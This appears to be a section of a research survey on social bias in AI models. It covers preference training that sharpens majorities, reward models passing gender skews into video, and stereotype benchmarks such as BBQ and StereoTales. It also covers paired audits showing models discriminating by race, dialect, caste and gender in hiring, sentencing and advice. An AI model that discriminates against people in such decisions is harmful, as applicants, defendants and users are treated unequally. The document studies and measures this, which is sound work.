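### When raters disagree

Preference training can also exaggerate a majority among the raters. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved this for groups with conflicting preferences. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer answer A, 20 per cent prefer answer B, and the original model gives both equally often. The raters favour A by 4 to 1, so a standard reward model gives A a reward log 4 higher than B's. Training then divides this difference by β. With β = 0.1, which is within the usual range, the difference becomes ten times as large. The trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are then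 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so it gives A 99.9999 per cent of the time.

This effect favours whatever most raters like, so it can work against typicality bias, which favours whatever the model already tended to write. If most raters preferred stories about women doctors, training could make a model write mostly those stories, even if it had previously written mostly about men. In one of Slocum's experiments, a preference-trained model asked for short stories about a doctor repeatedly wrote about a woman called Dr Amelia.

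The proof describes the best solution to the training problem, which a real training run may not reach. Raters also disagreed on 37 per cent of the comparisons in the data that Slocum and colleagues used. Much of that disagreement may have been chance, in which case following the majority is sensible. Their proposed fix splits the penalty into two parts so that developers can control variety separately. One setting should in theory reproduce the raters' shares, but quality declined when the researchers set variety very high, and a middle setting worked best.

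### When fine-tuning restores variety

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, is one kind of post-training that can make output more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows mathematically that fine-tuning can leave a model's output either too narrow or too varied, and that this error must shrink as the model gets closer to the distribution of the examples.

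They measured variety by how often two answers to the same question match. If people split evenly between yes and no, two people chosen at random agree half the time. If a model answers yes 90 per cent of the time, two of its answers match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is 1.64 times the human rate.

Skobelev's team asked four small open-weight models questions from three large opinion surveys, and told them which demographic group to answer for. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical rates between 1.6 and 2.9 times the human rate. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 answers from real respondents, all four came within 10 per cent of the human rate on every survey. With less data, the model that started closest to the human rate got worse on one survey, rising to 2.22 times that rate before it recovered. On programming tasks, two of the models initially produced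 more varied output than human programmers, and fine-tuning reduced that variety.

A developer with enough representative answers can therefore undo some of the narrowing. But the measure doesn't distinguish which answer is more common, so a model that answers yes 90 per cent of the time gets the same score as one that answers no 90 per cent of the time. The result also doesn't extend to preference training, where more data makes the reward estimate more accurate but doesn't remove the sharpening.

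### From human votes to generated video

Bias in raters' choices can pass through a reward model into the generative model trained with it. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced this bias through each stage for video models. Its test, VideoBiasEval, uses prompts for videos of a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or fishing. The prompts often specify the person's ethnicity but never their gender. Software then labels the people in the resulting videos. On a sample of 400 videos, its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels, especially for gender.

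Cai's team started with two public collections of votes between pairs of pictures. Voters favoured pictures of men for 18 of the 26 activities with enough data in HPDv2, and pictures of women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. The reward models trained on each collection favoured the same gender as its voters. The team then used three reward models to train copies of one video model. They also built two reward models from 2.94 million pairs of pictures that showed the same activity and ethnicity but different genders. They trained one to always prefer the man and the other to always prefer the woman.

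| Reward model used | Its lean (positive favours men) | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2 | +0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1, trained on unreleased data | −0.10 | 61% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The lean is the difference between the average scores for pictures of men and of women, after the researchers put the scores on a common scale. The reward model built to favour women reduced the skew in the videos from 0.80 to 0.31 on the study's own measure, where 0 is an even split and 1 is all men. Choosing the preference data deliberately can therefore undo much of a skew, though a careless choice can make it worse.

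The size of the effect is harder to predict than its direction. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, yet it changed the videos more than the reward model built for the purpose. When other developers used HPSv2.1 with two other scoring models to train a similar video model, the male skew rose from 0.76 to 0.83. A developer would have to test the finished videos, because the bias of one reward model isn't enough to predict the result.

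Correcting the gender bias also did not correct the ethnic bias. When the request named no ethnicity, two videos from the original model showed people of different ethnic groups only about 14 per cent of the time, and training with HPSv2.1 lowered this to about 10 per cent. Preference training made the videos more skewed, but it also made them look better, because people's appearance was more consistent within each video. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos in which the person's apparent gender never changed rose from 88.5 to 98.3 per cent.

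### Better reward models are not always less biased

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) used sentence pairs from StereoSet to test 27 models that score text. It compared the results with each model's rank on RewardBench, a standard test of how well such models judge chat, reasoning and safety. Among the 24 models with published ranks, higher-ranked ones more often gave the better score to the sentence that went against a racial or religious stereotype, with correlations of 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion. They did not show this improvement for gender, where the correlation was −0.37, too weak to rule out chance. Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes and none clearly favoured the opposite.

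An overall score can hide a model's biases when opposite leanings cancel out. Skywork-8B, a highly ranked reward model, looks almost neutral because it favoured the stereotype in 51 per cent of all pairs. But it favoured the stereotype in about 64 per cent of the pairs about gender and 58 per cent of those about professions, and in only 43 per cent of those about race and 40 per cent of those about religion.

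Avoiding stereotypes could also lead a model to favour irrelevant text. One model, InternLM2-7B, gave an irrelevant sentence a better score than a relevant but stereotypical one in 56 per cent of pairs. However, this result disappeared when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text.

The link between a reward model's rank and its racial or religious bias disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared only models built on the same family of language models. The link may therefore reflect the choice of starting model more than the reward model's quality. They did not train any chat models with these reward models, so the size of the effect on users remains unknown.

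### Training on earlier models' output

Sharpening could build up if models learn from text that earlier models wrote. If each generation copied the proportions exactly, a 60/40 split would stay at 60/40 on average. If each generation instead sharpened the split slightly, with γ = 1.2, the combined power after five generations would be 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and the split would be 73/27.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested such a feedback loop with a small language model with half a billion parameters. They first trained it on 27,752 real biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and was trained on them, for five rounds. In one version, it completed real biographies from their opening words, so it wrote about half of each text. In another, it wrote whole biographies after being shown three real examples.

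After each round, the researchers tested how well the model could identify people's professions from real biographies. Their gender gap score is higher when the model's accuracy differs more between men's and women's biographies. The table also includes scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing gets about 25 per cent.

| Round | Gender gap, completed biographies | MMLU | Gender gap, whole biographies | MMLU |
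|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 13.18 | 42.1% | 13.18 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 42.0% | 16.36 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.5% | 18.82 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.5% | 15.64 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.8% | 13.93 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.1% | 13.45 | 24.6% |

In both versions, the gap grew in the first round, while general knowledge had hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the usual performance measures could miss the growth. With whole biographies, the gap later fell back almost to its starting value, but this was hardly a recovery, because by then the model's knowledge score was no better than guessing.

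Proskurina and colleagues stress that the gap grew while the model got better at predicting its training text. But the training text in each round was the model's own writing, which is easier to predict than human writing, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. However, on another bias test, CrowS-Pairs, the model's preference for gender stereotypes with completed biographies was slightly lower after five rounds than before the loop.

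When the researchers restarted from the earlier model in each round and used the latest model only to write the biographies, the gap still grew, to about 18 or 19 by the fifth round. General knowledge fell much less, to between 37 and 39 per cent. The generated text can therefore widen the gap even if damage from repeated retraining does not accumulate.

*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) raises the possibility that bias in a feedback loop settles at a stable level, though it cites an earlier experiment in which repeatedly continuing a text increased bias by 15 to 30 per cent. Proskurina's loop was more extreme than ordinary development, because each round discarded the previous round's generated text and trained only on the new batch. Earlier studies found that keeping enough human writing in the training data can slow or prevent the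 loss of quality in such loops, but a developer would have to measure directly whether it also stops bias from growing.

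## What stereotypes do current models show in text and pictures, and how are they detected?

The quickest way to test a text model for stereotypes is with multiple-choice questions, because a program can mark the answers. Open-ended writing and pictures take more work to test, because someone first has to work out who appears in them.

### Multiple-choice tests

Parrish and colleagues published one of the best-known tests, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), in 2022. Its questions come in two versions. In an invented example, the first version reads, "Daniel and Sarah spent the afternoon assembling a bookcase. Who couldn't follow the instructions?" The model can choose Daniel, Sarah or "not enough information". Only the last answer is right, and a model that picks Sarah may be relying on a stereotype about women. The second version adds that Daniel gave up and Sarah finished the job, so the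 right answer is Daniel. A model that always chose "not enough information" would get this version wrong.

For the ambiguous version, BBQ's bias score is:

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2S/N − 1)

N is the number of answers that name a person, and S is the number of those that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions, choosing "not enough information" 990 times, the stereotypical person 9 times and the other person once, so N is 10 and S is 9. Its accuracy is 99 per cent and its bias score is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

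Leading models now answer nearly every BBQ question correctly. Le Jeune and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 99.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. But the hypothetical model above also scored very well, even though 9 of the 10 people it named fitted the stereotype. A high score shows that a model usually declines to guess, but it is little evidence of whether the guesses it does make are stereotyped.

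In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) examined those guesses by rewriting several bias tests in two forms and giving them to ten open-weight models. In one form, the model answers a yes-or-no question about a single person or group, such as whether Sarah was the one who couldn't follow the instructions. In the other, it must choose between two options, with no neutral answer. The researchers collected 25 answers to each prompt and reversed the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the first.

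When models had to choose between two people in BBQ's ambiguous questions about gender, with no neutral option, they favoured the stereotype. The share of stereotypical answers minus the share of opposite ones ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, depending on the model. A difference of 0.34 means that the model chose the stereotype about 67 per cent of the time. When the same models answered about one person at a time, the difference was seldom much above 0.1. With the neutral option restored, the models chose a person less often, but their remaining choices were still heavily skewed, as were their choices when they were told to answer at random. When the text contained the answer, results no longer differed between questions about two people and questions about one.

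Forcing a choice without evidence is artificial, and a person might also fall back on a stereotype. But some software accepts only "A" or "B" from a model, and models' near-perfect scores on BBQ don't predict how they behave with such software.

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the sentence-pair tests that the San Diego team used to follow bias through training, have more basic problems. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined both, along with two similar datasets, and found that such datasets often lack a precise definition of what they measure and contain ambiguous or unrealistic examples. If the two sentences in a pair differ in how natural they sound as well as in stereotype, a model may prefer one for its wording, as the untrained model in the San Diego study apparently did.

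A preference for the stereotyped sentence can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the version of StereoSet that Marcuzzi and colleagues used, models tended to rate the sentence that went against the stereotype as the more unusual one. That rating may accurately reflect how people write. It shows that the model has learned the stereotype, but not that the model would apply it to anyone.

### Stereotypes in free writing

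StereoTales, released in May 2026, tests which stereotypes models produce when they aren't given any to accept or reject. Le Jeune and colleagues asked 23 models for stories of about 200 words in ten languages, with prompts translated by native speakers. Each prompt specified one of 79 facts about the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to hospital. The model had to invent the rest. This produced 2,844 stories per model in each language, or about 650,000 in total. Three small language models then labelled the character's job, education, religion and 16 other characteristics in every story, and decided each label by majority vote.

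The researchers measured each association by its lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

P(b | a) is the share of characters with fact a who also have trait b, and P(b) is the share of all characters in the comparison who have trait b. For each model, 2,160 prompts specified the character's religion, and 360 specified a Jewish character. Suppose 108 of the 2,160 characters work in business, finance or law, including 45 of the 360 Jewish characters. That is 5 per cent of all the characters and 12.5 per cent of the Jewish characters, so the lift is 12.5 / 5 = 2.5. This is above the study's cut-off of 2, so the association would count if it also passed the statistical test.

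The cut-off misses some skews in common traits. If 60 per cent of all characters are men, the lift for men cannot exceed 1.67, even in a group where every character is a man.

The method found 1,580 different associations. Many are harmless, such as the one between being a child and being a student. To decide which were harmful, the researchers recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom. Each rated 50 associations on a five-point scale, which gave about eight ratings per association. The researchers called an association harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Every model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, alongside about 200 benign ones.

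| Fact in the prompt | Trait the models added | Models (of 23) | Average harm rating | Did raters think it common in reality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in agriculture | Illiterate | 5 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Lives in a city | Childless | 5 | 4.29 | Yes |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | 4.17 | Yes |
| Unemployed | Homeless | 15 | 4.14 | Yes |
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 | 3.88 | Yes |
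| Woman | Administrative job | 3 | 3.88 | Yes |
| Jewish | Works in business, finance or law | 9 | 3.86 | No |
| Child | Homeless | 5 | 1.57 | No |

Some of these ratings are odd. The raters considered it more harmful to link city life with childlessness than to link Jewish people with finance, and they saw almost no harm in portraying children as homeless. Only eight people rated each association, and they did not see any of the stories. About 90 per cent of the raters were White, and all lived in the UK, so they may have missed stereotypes that are offensive elsewhere. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore regard their counts as minimums, but the odd ratings suggest that some counts could also be too high.

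The labelling adds some error. When the researchers checked 30 stories by hand, the software's labels matched theirs every time for gender but only 73 per cent of the time for the character's field of work, which features in many of the harmful associations. In about half of the mismatches over work, the software had recorded "unknown" instead of naming a field. The prompt also asked for a story full of details about the character's background. A user who simply asks for a story may get fewer of these details, and so fewer stereotypes.

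The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Most of them work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes it as a specialist in AI security. A finding that standard tests miss a serious problem is good for Giskard's business. However, the company has published the stories, ratings and code, so anyone can repeat the analysis with different raters or a different cut-off.

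### How stereotypes change with the language

In a test of 23 models in ten languages, about half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two languages. In English, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Models linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A few associations, such as the one between women and administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages. The pattern across languages was much the same for all 23 models, so it probably comes from something they share, such as similar training text.

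The language also affected which groups fared badly. Models generally produced fewer harmful associations about the majority group where the language is spoken, and more about minorities there. Christians were an exception, with more harmful associations in the seven languages where Christianity is the default religion than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that "Christian" in an English prompt leads models to write about working-class Latin American immigrants, whose stereotypes then attach to the religion. Their method counts pairs of traits, so it can't test this explanation. A developer who tests a model only in English could miss much of what it writes about minorities in other languages.

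Saliou (2026) reports in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* that in France in August 2026, the comedian Alicia C'est Tout typed "I am alone with an Italian" into Google in French. The AI summary above the results suggested that she enjoy the Italian charm but trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the second sentence of the summary gave the numbers for the police and an emergency text service, in case she was in danger. Accusations of racism "swept French media", according to Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026).

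Two searches are weak evidence on their own, but Saliou repeated the experiment with Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude and a wider range of groups. All three favoured the Western nationalities tested over several African ones, to varying degrees, and all three treated "gitans", a French term for Roma people, as dangerous from the outset. This agrees with the StereoTales finding about local minorities, although a proper comparison would need the same questions in other languages.

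The searches also can't show where the bias came from. Google's model may have learned the association in training, or it may have summarized alarming web pages that the search returned for "Algerian".

According to Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026), Google acknowledged that such results were not what they should be and promised corrections, and the same searches later produced neutral answers that asked for more context. The article is a poor source, because AI software wrote it and no person reviewed it before publication. It also dates Google's reply to 20 August, three days before the comedian's discovery, according to Saliou. Even if the article is right, Google may have fixed only the searches that made the news. Checking this would take a test with new wordings and other nationalities.

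### Do larger models or better instructions help?

In StereoTales, larger models did no better than small ones. The median number of harmful associations was 34 for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones. Models that people preferred in a public ranking of chatbots produced slightly more harmful associations, with a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models. Twenty-one models are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign here that general progress removes the problem. Marcuzzi and colleagues found a clearer trend in their forced-choice tests, where bias grew with model size across 19 models.

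Le Jeune and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to the prompt. They ran 3,555 prompts through all the models and counted the associations that at least two models shared.

| Added instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Focus on fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| Do not rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

The general appeal to fairness made no measurable difference, but telling the models to avoid stereotypes clearly reduced the total. The fall in harmful associations, from 94 to 81, could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. Even if the fall is real, most harmful associations remained.

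Having a model review its own writing would not reliably catch the rest. When the 23 models rated the same associations as the British panel, their average ratings broadly agreed with the panel's, with a correlation of 0.62. But the models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about education, income, employment, religion and immigration, and overestimated it for gender. Education, income and employment were also among the subjects on which the models produced the most harmful associations, so an automatic reviewer would tend to underestimate harm on some of the subjects where it is most common.

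### Counting the words a model uses to reason

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to look for associations that people may not admit to. A person sorts words as quickly as possible under a rule that either fits a stereotype, such as grouping men with careers and women with family, or reverses it. If the reversed rule slows the person down, psychologists take the delay as a sign of the association.

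Lee and Lai adapted this test for AI in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and counted the tokens (pieces of words) in those steps instead of measuring reaction time. Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B) generally used more tokens when the rule went against the stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse. Lee and Lai connected this with its discussion of bias and stereotypes, which took up more tokens when the rule fitted a stereotype. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

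Extra tokens could be a sign of prejudice or just of a harder task. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) gave models logic problems that involved no social groups, and the models wrote more as the problems got larger. They also wrote more for "exclusive or" rules, which are true if exactly one of two conditions holds, than for simpler rules. A pairing that rarely appears in the training text might lengthen a model's reasoning in the same way, whether it concerns women and careers or insects and pleasant words.

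Evidence is mixed on whether token counts resemble human reaction times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared people with six models on difficult decisions about which online posts to moderate. Pairs of posts on which a model used twice as many tokens took people 6 to 21 per cent longer, depending on the model. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general match between reasoning models' token counts and human effort, although OpenAI's o4-mini did use more tokens on items that took people longer.

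Researchers could separate prejudice from unfamiliarity by comparing stereotypes with neutral pairings that are equally rare in the training text. If the reversed stereotype still took more tokens, rarity alone could not explain the difference. Claude's reversal raises another problem, because a model can also use extra tokens to consider whether a task is unfair. Researchers cannot tell from the token count alone whether a model is doing this or struggling with an unfamiliar idea, so they also have to read its reasoning.

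Token counts also don't show whether the final answer is biased. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning on reasoning reduced bias in answers to association tests by up to 91 per cent. The effect varied between models and subjects, and it was different for associations that had nothing to do with people. This suggests that models handle stereotypes differently from other associations, perhaps because developers have trained them to notice bias. Marcuzzi and colleagues, however, found that step-by-step reasoning strengthened the bias in their forced-choice tests and made it more consistent when they reworded the question. A result from one kind of test may therefore not hold for another, even when both compare a model's answers with and without reasoning.

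### Identifying people in pictures and videos

An audit of an image generator needs a label for each person in the pictures. Human annotators can supply one, but most large audits use software, such as a face classifier or a model that answers questions about images. Either way, the label describes how someone looks, and since the people in the pictures don't exist, there is no real gender or ethnicity to check it against. Most classifiers offer only "man" and "woman", which leaves non-binary people out of the results.

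Labelling errors can hide a skew. For example, a classifier might label 4 per cent of men as women and 10 per cent of women as men.

| Women actually depicted (invented figures) | Women according to the classifier |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 47.0% |

The errors pull the results towards the middle, so the generator looks less biased than it is. The effect is greatest when a group is nearly absent, because even a small share of mislabelled men can outnumber the women. If the auditors know both error rates, they can correct the result:

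actual share = (measured share − f) / (1 − f − g)

Here f is the share of men labelled as women and g is the share of women labelled as men. For the first row, (0.0572 − 0.04) / 0.86 gives 2 per cent again. But the correction is only accurate if the estimates of f and g are. Gupta and Brown, for example, checked only 50 faces by hand and found two errors, so the true error rate could be as high as about 14 per cent.

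Some researchers avoid classifying faces. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, used CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar they are. They generated pictures of men and of women as reference points, then calculated:

association = average similarity to pictures of men − average similarity to pictures of women

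If a picture of an engineer has an average similarity of 0.62 to the pictures of men and 0.57 to those of women, its score is the difference, 0.05. A negative score means a closer association with women. The researchers added four such scores, which compared pictures and text in different combinations. For both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, two older generators, the total was 0.05 for engineers and −0.10 for nurses.

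It is hard to tell from these scores who appears in the pictures. For example, CLIP may have learned to associate hair dryers with women, so a picture of a hair dryer could score as female with nobody in it. Mandal and colleagues chose CLIP partly because both generators already use it to interpret prompts, and an outside classifier might add a bias of its own. But this means CLIP's associations can affect both the pictures and the measurement.

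Their measure of amplification can also mislead because it divides the association between pictures and text by the association already present in the text. A score may therefore be very high only because the text association is close to zero. DALL-E 2 scored 26 for gymnastics and about 5 for nurses, although nurses had the stronger overall association with women.

Audits published in 2026, such as Gupta and Brown's, still found large skews in pictures of people at work. Each audit describes only the model versions it tested, and a developer can change a generator's output by retraining the model or rewriting users' prompts before they reach it.

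Video adds another difficulty because the software has to combine labels from many frames. In VideoBiasEval, these labels were more reliable for gender than for ethnicity, so a measured skew in ethnicity is less certain than one in gender.

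## Do models discriminate when they judge people, and how is that tested?

Stereotypes in a model's stories are only weak evidence of how it makes decisions, so researchers test its decisions directly, usually with a paired audit. They give the model two cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compare the decisions.

### From employers to models

Economists developed the paired audit to study employers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Applicants with distinctively White names got about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days,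 and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this design to 14 language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and only their names differed. The model saw one candidate at a time and was told to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second set of 48,048 pairs compared men with women.

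### Counting the pairs that split

Most pairs tell us nothing about bias, because both candidates get the same answer. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White candidate gets a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black candidate does. With n pairs in total, the gap in percentage points is:

gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

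McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a difference. If the model favoured neither group, the 1,396 split pairs should divide roughly evenly, with about 698 on each side. The test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, so a value of 186 effectively rules out chance. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each advertisement is shared by four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis by resampling whole advertisements, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

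They describe this gap as larger than the human one, which they give as 1.6 points, but Kline's main result is 2.1 points, so the two gaps are about equal. The same gap has different implications for employers and the model, because GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" for 91 per cent of candidates. Employers contacted White applicants about 9 per cent more often than Black applicants, while the model answered "yes" for White applicants only about 2 per cent more often. Employers were about 3 per cent more likely to turn down Black applicants than White ones, while the model was about 27 per cent more likely to do so.

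### Has hiring bias changed direction?

None of the 13 later models, released between 2024 and 2026, clearly favoured White names. In this table, a positive gap means the model favoured White candidates or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black candidates or women.

| Model | Only White candidate approved | Only Black candidate approved | Race gap (95% range) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
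| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not tested |
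| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |

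Nine models favoured Black names, though the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast could be due to chance after correction for testing 14 models. Four others showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that clearly favoured men. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women, and the other two showed no clear gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality, towards favouring Black and female candidates, and that newer methods have brought some of them back towards neutrality. They regard a bias in either direction as unfair. The audit gives good evidence that the later models don't share GPT-3.5-turbo's bias. Its evidence of a trend over time is weaker, because it includes only one model from 2023 and models released close together differ widely. Two Llama models from 2024 are 2.85 points apart, slightly more than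 the 2.73 points between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also did not compare pretrained and post-trained versions of any model, so they could not test whether post-training caused the change.

The format of the test also limits what it shows about real hiring. Each model gave a one-word answer, and the researchers switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. An employer might have a model reason at length, score applicants or rank them. Reasoning has reduced bias in some tests and increased it in others, so these figures may not apply to those uses.

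### Prejudice against a dialect

A model can also infer someone's background from how they write. African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on texts in this dialect and in standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers asked the models about each text's writer without mentioning race.

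The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the researchers said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English texts and 22.8 per cent of cases with standard English texts.

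Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes when asked directly about African Americans, but only negative ones when given text in African American English. They also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback. GPT-3.5's stereotypes were more favourable when it was asked directly, but not when it responded to the dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

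Those models are now old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning but were in different dialects. All three models tended to rate the standard English version higher on good traits and lower on bad ones.

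The researchers measured the bias with Cohen's d, calculated here as the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect. When the models rated each tweet separately, all three showed an effect of about 0.6 to 0.7 in their ratings of how articulate the tweets were. Showing both tweets together made the bias stronger overall, and DeepSeek-V3's effects grew by 52 per cent on average. This fits the earlier finding that models show more bias when they have to choose between two people. It matters in practice because employers who ask a model to rank applicants are asking it to make this kind of comparison.

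Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more than any other model in the hiring audit, yet it rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent. The two tests used different tasks as well as different signals of race (names and dialect), so dialect may not explain the whole contrast. But the hiring result doesn't show that the model treats Black people favourably in general.

### Caste in matchmaking

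Paired audits can also cover decisions outside employment. Caste is a hereditary system of social rank in South Asia, with Brahmins at the top and Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables", at the bottom. In *Sima Alunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took 200 profiles from the Indian matrimonial site Shaadi.com and made 25 versions of each by changing the caste and income. Five models rated the profiles out of 10 from the point of view of a 25-year-old from a traditional family, whose caste the prompt specified.

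When rating social acceptance from the viewpoint of a Brahmin man, GPT-5-nano gave a Brahmin woman an estimated 9.76 and a Dalit woman with the same profile 6.45. Moving a woman from the highest income bracket to the lowest reduced her rating by only 0.27. BharatGPT, a model made for Indian languages and culture, also gave Dalits lower ratings. A small Qwen model rated the castes much more evenly.

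These ratings are hard to interpret because the prompt is partly a request for a prediction. A traditional Brahmin family may well object to a Dalit bride, and according to a 2012 survey only about 5 per cent of Indian marriages crossed caste lines. A model that gave every match the same score for social acceptance would describe such families inaccurately. The audit would need a second prompt, without the traditional family, to show how far the models apply the hierarchy when nobody asks about it. But if a matchmaking site ranked profiles by these scores, it would show Dalit users to fewer Brahmins whatever the reason for the scores, so the distinction might make little difference to those users.

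### Blame in personal conflicts

Models also judge people when they give advice. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 accounts of bad behaviour told by the person responsible. In one, somebody who keeps bees with a partner has spent the money meant for the bees' winter sugar. Each account has a version that begins "I am a man" and another that begins "I am a woman". A separate model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored the replies for blame, sympathy and other qualities.

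All 10 models were harsher on men. In conflicts within couples, the score for placing full blame on the narrator averaged 23 percentage points higher for men. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 90.2 per cent for men and 67.9 per cent for women. Women also got more sympathy. In public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the average gap in blame was only about 6 points.

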